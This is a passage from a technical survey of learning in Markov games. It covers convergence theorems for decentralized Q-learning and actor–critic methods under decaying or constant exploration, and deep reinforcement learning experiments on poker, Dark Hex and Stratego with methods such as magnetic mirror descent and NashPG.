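Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, prove convergence for two players with much less information. Each player sees the current state, its own actions and its own payoffs. It knows the discount factor and a limit on the size of payoffs, but it doesn't see the opponent's actions and need not know that there is an opponent. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions in each state and an estimate v(s) for each state. After playing a in state s, receiving r and moving to s′, it makes two updates:

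$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha_c}{p(a)}\,\big[r + \gamma\,v(s') - q(s,a)\big]$$

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \beta_c\,\Big[\sum_b p(b)\,q(s,b) - v(s)\Big]$$

c is the number of visits to s, and p is the softmax response to the estimates for s. The division by p(a), with steps capped at 1, comes from Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning.

The step size β shrinks faster than α, for example like 1/c against 1/c^0.9. The state values eventually change so slowly that each state behaves like a fixed zero-sum matrix game, in which individual Q-learning settles at a QRE. Each v(s) therefore moves toward the equilibrium payoff of its stage game, as in Shapley's procedure. This separation of speeds can take a long time to develop, since with these step sizes α is only about four times as large as β after a million visits.

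The two players keep separate state values, which need not sum to zero, so the stage games are not exactly zero-sum during learning. Sayin and colleagues prove that this mismatch converges to zero.

The limit is exact only if the temperature goes to zero. The schedule they propose is

$$\frac{1}{\tau_c} = \frac{1}{\tau_1} + \frac{\kappa}{4D}\,\ln c$$

where D is the largest possible payoff in one round divided by 1 − γ, and κ is a constant below 1 that depends on the step size. Like the logarithmic cooling rules for a single learner, it keeps the probability of every action from shrinking too fast. In a simulated game with five states, Sayin and colleagues set γ = 0.6, κ = 0.63 and a starting temperature of 0.07. After a million visits to a state, the temperature is still 0.066, and it would take about 10⁹⁸ visits to fall to half its starting value. The value estimates came close to the equilibrium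 values in that simulation, but mainly because the temperature was low from the start.

The exact result also restricts the game. Whatever the players do, they must have a positive chance of reaching every state from every other within a bounded number of rounds. Otherwise, as exploration fades, they could stop visiting some states before learning their values. If the temperature levels off at some τ_min above zero, the players keep trying every action, so it is enough that some sequence of actions leads from each state to each other one. The value estimates then end up within

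$$\tau_{\min}\,\ln(k_1 k_2)\;g(\gamma)$$

of the equilibrium values, where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of actions and g(γ) is about 15 at γ = 0.6 and about 820 at γ = 0.95. With two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and τ_min = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.6. At γ = 0.95 it is 11, on a scale that runs from −20 to 20.

The theorem covers the value estimates and a weighted average of each player's past strategies, but not the strategies they are currently using. It also guarantees that if a player's opponent settles on a fixed strategy, the player learns a best response, either approximate or exact depending on the temperature.

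### Freezing strategies while everyone explores

Arslan and Yüksel keep the players' strategies fixed instead of slowing the updates to the state values. Their method is for weakly acyclic games. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of deterministic strategies, the players can reach a Nash equilibrium by switching one at a time to best responses that improve their payoffs. Some sequences of switches may cycle, as long as the players can leave each cycle by switching differently. Games in which all players have the same payoffs and discount factor are weakly acyclic, but matching pennies is not, because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

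The players divide time into exploration phases. During each phase, a player has a fixed main strategy, which it follows with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise it chooses at random. It updates its estimates throughout the phase by ordinary Q-learning. When the phase ends, the player keeps its main strategy if that strategy is close to optimal according to its estimates. Otherwise, it keeps the strategy with a fixed probability, called inertia, or switches to a near-best response.

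Within a phase, each player's opponents keep the same strategies and the same exploration rate. The environment is therefore stationary, and the convergence theorem for a single Q-learner applies to every player. If the exploration rate decayed within the phase, the environment would no longer be stationary, so Arslan and Yüksel keep ε constant and make the phases longer instead. The value of ε has to be small enough that the best response to opponents who sometimes act at random is also a best response to their main strategies.

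The players need inertia because they revise their strategies at the same time. Without it, two players who want to match but currently differ would both switch in every phase and never match. With an inertia of one half, each player keeps its current strategy with probability one half, so in each phase where they differ there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them switches, and after that they match.

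If all phases are long enough, then after enough of them the main strategies form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the main strategies settle at a single equilibrium with probability 1. The players still make random choices, so their actual play deviates from it.

The players need no information about one another's actions or payoffs, but they must start and end their phases together. If one player revised its strategy during another's phase, the other would again be learning against a changing strategy. Phases must also be long. With ε = 0.05 and two actions, a player tries the action outside its main strategy on one in 40 visits to a state. To collect 100 such trials in each of ten equally common states, it needs about 40,000 rounds for each revision of its strategy. Martucci and colleagues, whose extension of the method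 is described below, report that Yongacoglu and colleagues analyzed a version with unsynchronized phases in 2025.

### How many rounds zero-sum players need

Neither of these theorems gives a convergence rate. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives one for players who see only the state and their own payoffs. Each player runs a form of Leslie and Collins's actor–critic process, but at a constant temperature. Each player keeps its state values fixed for a block of rounds, then replaces them with the average payoffs that its estimates and strategy imply. The players therefore have to use the same block length.

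The number of rounds needed to bring the expected exploitability gap down to

$$\delta + C\,\frac{\tau \ln k}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

grows like 1/δ², up to logarithms, where k is the larger number of actions and C is a constant. In a matrix game the rate is 1/δ and the remaining error is 2τ ln k. Learning is slower in Markov games because the players' separate state values make the stage games only approximately zero-sum. More rounds do not reduce the second term, which comes from the constant temperature. At γ = 0.95 the division by (1 − γ)² multiplies it by 400, because small mistakes recur in every later round.

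Lowering τ reduces this error but makes learning far slower. For matrix games with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, a later version of the analysis requires the step size for strategies to be at most 3 × 10⁻²⁹ times the step size for estimates when τ = 0.1. Softmax barely explores at that temperature, so players learn slowly about the payoffs of actions they rarely try.

The later version, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds explicit exploration. Its algorithm reaches a true δ-Nash equilibrium, with no smoothing error, in a number of rounds that grows like 1/δ⁸ in both matrix games and Markov games. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 10¹⁶ rounds, compared with about 10⁸ for the log-barrier method in matrix games. The log-barrier method is specially designed, however, whereas this algorithm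 is close to ordinary actor–critic learning.

The bound for the earlier algorithm holds for one fixed temperature. Chen and colleagues left the analysis of a falling temperature to future work and suspected it would be much harder. They noted that nobody had published such an analysis even for a single Q-learner with decaying exploration.

### Exploration at a constant rate

Several results from 2026 accept permanent exploration and measure what it costs. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, use three learning speeds. The action estimates move fastest, the stored strategy more slowly and the state values slowest. The strategy moves toward an epsilon-greedy response with constant ε. With probability 1, the most that any player could gain by deviating from the current strategies eventually falls to at most

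$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where r_max is the largest payoff in absolute value. The proof treats exploration as part of the game. Each player picks an action, and the environment sometimes replaces it with a random one. The players' strategies without exploration converge to an equilibrium of this altered game, and the bound gives the most that exploration can cost in the original. With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.125 at γ = 0.6 but 8 at γ = 0.95. Bringing it down to 0.1 at γ = 0.95 would require an exploration rate of about one in 8,000.

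The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and common-payoff games with any number of players, provided that any action can lead from any state to any other in one round. Common-payoff games were harder because they can have equilibria with different payoffs. For these games the proof cannot use Shapley's shrinking error, and instead shows that the shared value never falls by more than a vanishing amount.

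Moving toward a softmax response can lower a player's payoff, which is one reason to use epsilon-greedy responses instead. Suppose a player uses the better of two actions 95% of the time and the two actions' payoffs differ only slightly. The softmax response may be close to 50–50, so moving toward it makes the player use the better action less often. The epsilon-greedy response at ε = 0.1 plays the better action 95% of the time, the most the stored strategy allows, so moving toward it never lowers the payoff.

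Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, change what counts as an equilibrium. Their players choose only among epsilon-greedy strategies with a fixed ε, and at equilibrium none would gain by switching to another strategy of this kind. The algorithm keeps Arslan and Yüksel's synchronized phases but differs in two ways:

- A player's estimates include its own future exploration. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state as if the player would choose the best action there, while the rule here (expected SARSA) averages over the actions an epsilon-greedy player would take.
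- At the end of a phase, a player moves the values that guide its behavior only part of the way toward the newly learned ones.

The first change removes the requirement that ε be small. For any ε between 0 and 1, players in games that are weakly acyclic for epsilon-greedy strategies reach an epsilon-greedy equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the phases are long enough. Such an equilibrium may be far from a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for instance, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than 60% of the time, so all-stag is an epsilon-greedy equilibrium only for ε below 0.8. At ε = 0.1, a player at this equilibrium could gain 0.044 by giving up exploration.

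The second change affects which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose a player's current values favor one action by 1, and the player moves them a tenth of the way toward the new values after each phase. If the new values favor the other action by 1, the player switches after seven phases. If they favor it by 2, the player switches after four. Players with more to gain therefore switch sooner, and the others learn against the changed behavior. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, slower updating favored cooperation for some payoffs and defection for others, depending on the sizes of these differences.

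### When values adjust faster than strategies

The two-state matching pennies game shows what can happen when state values are fast. Geng and colleagues analyze actor–critic learners whose value estimates, including those for future play, keep up with the current strategies, while the strategies change slowly. An entropy bonus with weight τ supplies the exploration, and the resting points are softmax responses at temperature τ. If z is the log-odds of one action over another in some state, and g is the difference in their values, the strategies follow

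$$\dot z = g - \tau z$$

This is the equation for softmax learning in matrix games, except that g now includes future payoffs, which depend on every player's strategy in every state.

At temperature τ = 0, the equation preserves a weighted volume in the space of strategies, so no equilibrium that mixes all actions can attract nearby play. With discount factor γ = 0, players in the two-state game circle each state's equilibrium separately. At γ = 0.95 their paths are chaotic, and strategies that start 0.001 apart soon differ completely. With τ = 0.1, all ten simulated runs converged to 50–50. Linearizing the equation at that equilibrium shows that it is locally stable for any τ > 0 and any discount factor, because small deviations don't change the state values to first order. In other games, τ must exceed the rate at which deviations near the equilibrium would otherwise grow.

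Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 5. Any defection sends the players to a degraded state where both earn nothing and have a 5% chance of recovering each round. At γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 40 to each player. A player who defects once gets 5 and then expects about 11 from later rounds, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone loses 1.

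At τ = 0.5, about half of the starting points lead to cooperation and the rest lead to defection. At τ = 1.5, all of them lead to cooperation. At that temperature, a player who thinks that cooperating yields 1 less than defecting still cooperates 34% of the time. If both players do so, they avoid the degraded state often enough to shrink this difference, and they cooperate more until cooperating becomes the better choice. At τ = 5.5, there is too much exploration for this to happen, and the only resting point has both players cooperating 51% of the time.

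Geng and colleagues hold the temperature constant, but their equation implies that slow cooling from a high temperature would end at the cooperative equilibrium. The 51% resting point shifts slightly as the temperature falls and disappears just below τ = 2, where play moves to almost complete cooperation. A resting point near defection appears only below about 0.9, and by then the players are far from it. In the stag hunt, by contrast, heating and cooling left the players at the worse equilibrium.

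### What the players have to know or share

All the convergence theorems in the table are for players who see the current state and their own payoffs but not one another's actions.

| Result | Games | Limit of learning | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues, falling temperature | Two-player zero-sum | Exact equilibrium, for state values and averaged strategies | Every state reachable whatever the players do |
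| Arslan and Yüksel | Weakly acyclic | Exact equilibrium, for main strategies | Synchronized phases, small constant ε |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Two-player zero-sum | Approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to τ | Same block length |
| Donmez and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum, common payoff | Approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to ε | Every state reachable in one round |
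| Martucci and colleagues | Weakly acyclic for epsilon-greedy strategies | Equilibrium among epsilon-greedy strategies | Synchronized phases |

Of the guarantees here, only the zero-sum one carries over to games with changing states while exploration fades to zero, and it needs a logarithmic schedule. For common-payoff games, the theorems keep exploration constant and either synchronize the players or leave a permanent error. Fictitious play converges in generic two-player matrix games where one player has only two actions, but Arslan and Yüksel cite a proof that one extension of it fails in a Markov game with two players, two actions each and two states.

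The theorems also assume that a player can store an estimate for every state. In larger games, players use a neural network instead of a table of estimates, and the proofs no longer apply.

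## Experiments with deep multi-agent reinforcement learning

Poker and the board game Stratego have far too many states to keep an estimate for each one in a table, so researchers train neural networks, which can generalize to states not seen in training. Researchers have to test whether decaying exploration still brings play close to equilibrium.

### How a neural network explores

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The player is usually epsilon-greedy, with an exploration rate that falls during training.

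Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs action probabilities directly, and they adjust it in the direction that raises the average payoff. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the strategy. An action whose probability gets close to zero produces almost no data, so programmers add a bonus for entropy. At a single decision with action values q(a), the player then maximizes

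$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) + \tau H(p)$$

The QRE is the equilibrium under this altered payoff, so the weight on the bonus acts as a temperature. Many PPO programs also divide their payoff estimates by the standard deviation within each batch. The effective temperature is then the weight times that standard deviation, so it can drift even when the weight stays fixed.

### Measuring exploitability when information is hidden

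Most of the experiments use two-player zero-sum games in which each player sees only part of the situation, such as its own cards. An information state is everything a player has seen so far, and a strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions at each information state. A program computes a best response by holding the opponent's strategy fixed and working backward from the end of the game. Exploitability is the average of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, which is half the exploitability gap defined earlier. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game.

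Three-card Kuhn poker has 12 information states, and six-card Leduc poker has 936. For years these small games were the main ones with exact results. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) introduced software that computes exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with about 6 to 27 million information states. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are forms of Hex and tic-tac-toe on a 3×3 board in which players cannot see each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" forms, a player who tries an occupied cell loses its turn.

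In larger games, researchers freeze the learned strategy, train a new network to beat it, and report the new network's winnings. These winnings give a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

### Averaging past strategies

One way to avoid cycling, taken from fictitious play, is to use the average of past strategies. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, did this with neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two networks. The first learns a best response by Q-learning. The second learns to imitate the first network's past choices and so approximates their average. A player follows the average network in 90% of games and the best-response network in the rest. The exploration rate of the best-response network starts at 0.06 and falls to zero like 1/√t. Leslie and Collins's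 theorem on fictitious play allows mistakes that fade in this way, but it does not cover the errors of the networks.

In Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play reduced exploitability to 0.06. Heinrich and Silver also tested ordinary DQN players with decaying exploration under 12 combinations of settings. Even with the best combination, the greedy strategy remained highly exploitable, as one would expect of a deterministic strategy in poker. The average of the DQN players' past behavior did not approach equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the data. DQN players generate all their experience with their latest near-greedy strategies, so the games resemble one another and cover few situations. With neural fictitious self-play, the opponents' behavior changes more and more slowly, which gives the networks steadier data.

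### Magnetic mirror descent

Averaging takes a second network and a large memory. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, wanted the current strategies to converge instead. In their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, each player moves from its current strategy p_t to the strategy p that maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) - \tau\,D(p\,\|\,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D(p\,\|\,p_t)$$

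where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ρ is a reference strategy called the magnet, and η is the step size. If ρ is uniform over k actions, D(p‖ρ) equals ln k − H(p), so the middle term is the entropy bonus. The last term keeps the new strategy close to the old one. With two actions, log-odds ℓ and payoff gap g, the update is

$$\ell_{t+1} = \frac{\ell_t + \eta g}{1+\eta\tau}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell_{t+1}-\ell_t = \eta\,(g - \tau\,\ell_{t+1})$$

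This is the softmax learning equation in discrete steps.

Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum matrix games with exact payoffs, play converges to the QRE if

$$\eta \le \frac{\tau}{L^2}$$

where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each step then divides the distance to the QRE by at least 1 + ητ. With L = 1 and the largest permitted step, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 230 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 23,000 at τ = 0.01.

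In matching pennies the condition is nearly exact, because the step-size limit given earlier for softmax learners is about 2τ at low temperatures when written in terms of η.

The update converged in the experiments when the players applied it separately at each information state of a poker-like game, but no proof covers this case. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that another policy-gradient method has best-iterate convergence in such games, meaning that some strategy along the way, not necessarily the last, comes close to the target. The target is an equilibrium of the game with a regularization term added, so it can still be exploitable in the original game.

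### Lowering the temperature

To reach a Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues proposed lowering τ during play, and they tested this under three conditions.

In the experiments with exact payoffs, both τ and η fell like 1/√t in four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. The current strategies converged about as fast as counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving poker-like games, although an improved version of it was faster. In matrix games taken from Diplomacy, η stayed at 0.1 and τ was 0.2/√t, which violates the theorem's condition after the fourth step. The algorithm still tended to catch up with counterfactual regret minimization in longer runs, so the condition isn't necessary in every game.

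Learning from the payoffs of sampled games required far higher temperatures. In Kuhn poker, the temperature was τ = 50/√t, with η = 0.1/√t, so it was still 0.05 after a million iterations. A sampling version of counterfactual regret minimization generally did better.

The neural-network version modified PPO, with both τ and η set to 0.05 × √(10⁷/t) at step t. The temperature fell from 0.16 after a million steps to 0.05 when training ended at ten million. Sokota and colleagues estimated exploitability by training a DQN opponent, with five runs per algorithm.

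| Strategy | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first legal action | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, default settings, 10 million steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Neural fictitious self-play, 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 1 million steps | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 10 million steps | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A falling temperature worked here, but training stopped while the temperature was still well above zero. The comparison was also uneven, because Sokota and colleagues tuned the schedule for their own algorithm and left the other two at their defaults.

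### Moving the reference strategy instead

There is another way to remove the bias of the QRE. Suppose the reference strategy is not uniform but has log-odds r. The player then comes to rest where

$$g = \tau\,(\ell - r)$$

If the reference equals the strategy the player has reached, the payoff gap is zero, as a mixed Nash equilibrium requires. Players can therefore keep τ fixed, let play settle, use the settled strategy as the new reference, and repeat.

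*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a system that learned Stratego from scratch by playing against itself and reached the level of human experts. In Stratego, each player hides the identity of its pieces. DeepNash's learning method, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), changes the payoffs to penalize departures from a reference strategy, runs learning based on the replicator equation until it reaches a fixed point, then makes that point the new reference and repeats. Stratego is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so the evidence that DeepNash is near equilibrium is indirect.

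The asymmetric matching pennies game from the discussion of QRE shows how resetting works. In its only equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4. We start with a uniform reference, keep τ at 1, and solve each round exactly.

| Round | First player, first action | Second player, first action | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.17 |
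| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.04 |

The players spiral inward, and near the equilibrium each round cuts their distance from it by 36%. After ten rounds, the most a player can gain by deviating is below 0.01. Cooling with a uniform reference has to lower the temperature to about 0.05 to reach that level, and it needs a step size twenty times smaller to satisfy the same condition.

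Resetting also makes exploration fade, but only for inferior actions. At τ = 1, the odds of an action whose payoff is always 1 lower than the alternative's are divided by e each round, so after ten rounds they are about 1 in 22,000. Actions used in a mixed equilibrium keep their probabilities. Sokota and colleagues tried a gradual form, in which the reference trails slowly behind the current strategy, in small games with exact payoffs. They found that it may converge much faster than lowering the temperature does.

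### A declining weight in Kuhn poker

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, tested lowering the weight on the regularization term while the players learn from sampled games. They chose Kuhn poker because exploitability is easy to compute in that game. They trained the players with a PPO version of magnetic mirror descent, starting the weight at 0.2 or 0.4 and lowering it linearly to 0.001. In half the settings, the learning rate also fell linearly to zero. They ran each setting four times.

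Exploitability first fell steadily in every setting and then rose as the weight became small. Lowering the learning rate as well slowed training but didn't prevent the rise. Yu and colleagues conclude that a declining weight is inherently unstable with sampled data. They point to the condition that links weight and step size, which they write as

$$\tau \ge \mu\,\eta\,L^2$$

where μ measures how strongly the regularization term curves. With μ = 1 it is the condition of Sokota and colleagues.

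The condition can explain the rise when only the weight declines, but it explains the other runs less well. If the learning rate acts as η, then η/τ never exceeds its starting value when η falls linearly to zero and τ falls linearly to 0.001, so a condition that held at the start would have held throughout. Sampling noise is another possible cause. The force that corrects errors is proportional to ητ, which falls to about 1% of its initial value when 90% of training is over. The experiment does not separate these causes, and a network's learning rate is only a rough stand-in for η.

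Runs with a constant weight also suggest that noise is the cause. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, final exploitability was U-shaped in the weight for all three methods Yu and colleagues compared, and 0.2 worked well for each. A schedule that ends at 0.001 passes through the low weights that did badly when held constant. The schedule that starts at 0.2 spends the last quarter of training below 0.05, the lowest value Sokota and colleagues used in their neural-network experiments.

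The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a weight that declines to a moderate level can work, while one that declined almost to zero failed in this test. But the test used only one tiny game and one shape of schedule, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might reduce the problem.

### NashPG

Their alternative keeps the weight constant and resets the reference. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games with exact payoffs, each completed round brings the strategies strictly closer to equilibrium, and that the process converges to one. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every pure strategy positive probability. It rests on the inequality

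$$D(z^*\|\rho) \ge D(z^*\|\rho') + D(\rho'\|\rho)$$

for the divergence D that the regularization uses, where z* is an equilibrium, ρ the old reference and ρ′ the new one. Unless the reference stops moving, the distance to z* has to shrink.

NashPG, the practical version, is standard PPO with an added penalty for departing from the reference, which takes about 20 extra lines of code. It resets the reference after a fixed number of updates, whether or not play has settled, and has no convergence guarantee. In most games, Yu and colleagues used 25 rounds of 10,000 updates with a penalty weight of 0.2.

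They compared NashPG with four other algorithms in seven games, with five runs each. In the four games where they could compute exploitability exactly, NashPG did about as well as the others in Kuhn poker and as well or better in the other three. In the three large games, they also had the final strategies play each other. NashPG beat magnetic mirror descent by 0.111 per game in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, on a scale where 1 is a player's whole stack. Its leads of 0.008 in liar's dice and 0.004 in Battleship were within the noise.

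Resetting still requires choosing a weight. A weight that is too small lets noise dominate, and one that is too large slows the approach to equilibrium. These comparisons used magnetic mirror descent with a constant weight, so they do not show how NashPG would perform against a carefully tuned schedule that stops at a moderate temperature.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the learning rule inside R-NaD with PPO. This sometimes hurt performance in the two poker games with few information states but improved it substantially in larger games. A resetting method's performance therefore depends heavily on the learning rule inside it.

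### Seven thousand runs with a constant bonus

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had performed poorly in hidden-information games because earlier researchers set its entropy bonus too low. They tested PPO and two other general policy-gradient methods, one of them magnetic mirror descent, against four algorithms built for such games, including neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD.

They tried 50 random settings of each algorithm on their five games, with three runs per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran each of the five best settings for each algorithm and game ten more times, which added 1,750 runs. This second stage guards against settings that looked good only by luck. Each run lasted ten million steps.

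None of the four specialized algorithms outperformed the three general ones, which performed about equally well. Results depended heavily on the entropy weight. The best average results came from weights between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Sokota and colleagues found that the PPO players they tested were as exploitable as a fixed sequence of moves, but those players came from a library whose default is 0. Other settings also differed between the two studies, but the contrast suggests that those players explored too little.

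Rudolph and colleagues held the entropy weight constant during each run and let the learning rate fall. This makes the step-size condition easier to satisfy over time, whereas lowering only the weight makes it harder. They did not test a declining weight. Their versions of neural fictitious self-play used an exploration rate that decayed from 0.06 to 0.001 by default, but the algorithms differ in too many other ways to attribute the poor results of neural fictitious self-play to the schedule.

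They also caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and that exploitability was still falling when training stopped. Yu and colleagues reran four of the seven algorithms with their own code, and the methods based on past best responses again often did worse than those with a regularization term.

Even the better algorithms remain far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues repeated Sokota's test of magnetic mirror descent, they measured an approximate exploitability of 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, which means a trained opponent won about 60% of the games. A solver that stores the whole game in a table reached about 0.001 after 512 passes.

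### Games that are not zero-sum

These experiments cover two-player zero-sum games, the most favorable case for softmax learning. In many other games, play becomes unstable as the temperature falls, so good results with a declining bonus in poker may not carry over to them.

The outcome is also harder to measure. Calvano and colleagues could check whether their pricing programs were playing best responses because each program had only 225 states. In a large game with many players, researchers would have to train a replacement for each player in turn, and each replacement would give only a lower bound on what that player could gain by deviating. Researchers who study cooperative games usually report the team's score instead, which does not show whether any player could do better by deviating. Even an exploitability of zero, meaning that no player could gain by deviating, would not show which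 of several equilibria the players had reached.

Resetting the reference also loses its guarantee. In the ring of three, each player wants to differ from the one before. If the players reset a reference close to 50–50 and solve each round exactly, small deviations from the only equilibrium grow by about 15% a round with a weight of 1. With a weight below 1/4, softmax learners cycle and never finish a round. Play that starts near the equilibrium returns to it only with weights between 1/4 and 1/2, and a designer would have to know the game to find that range.
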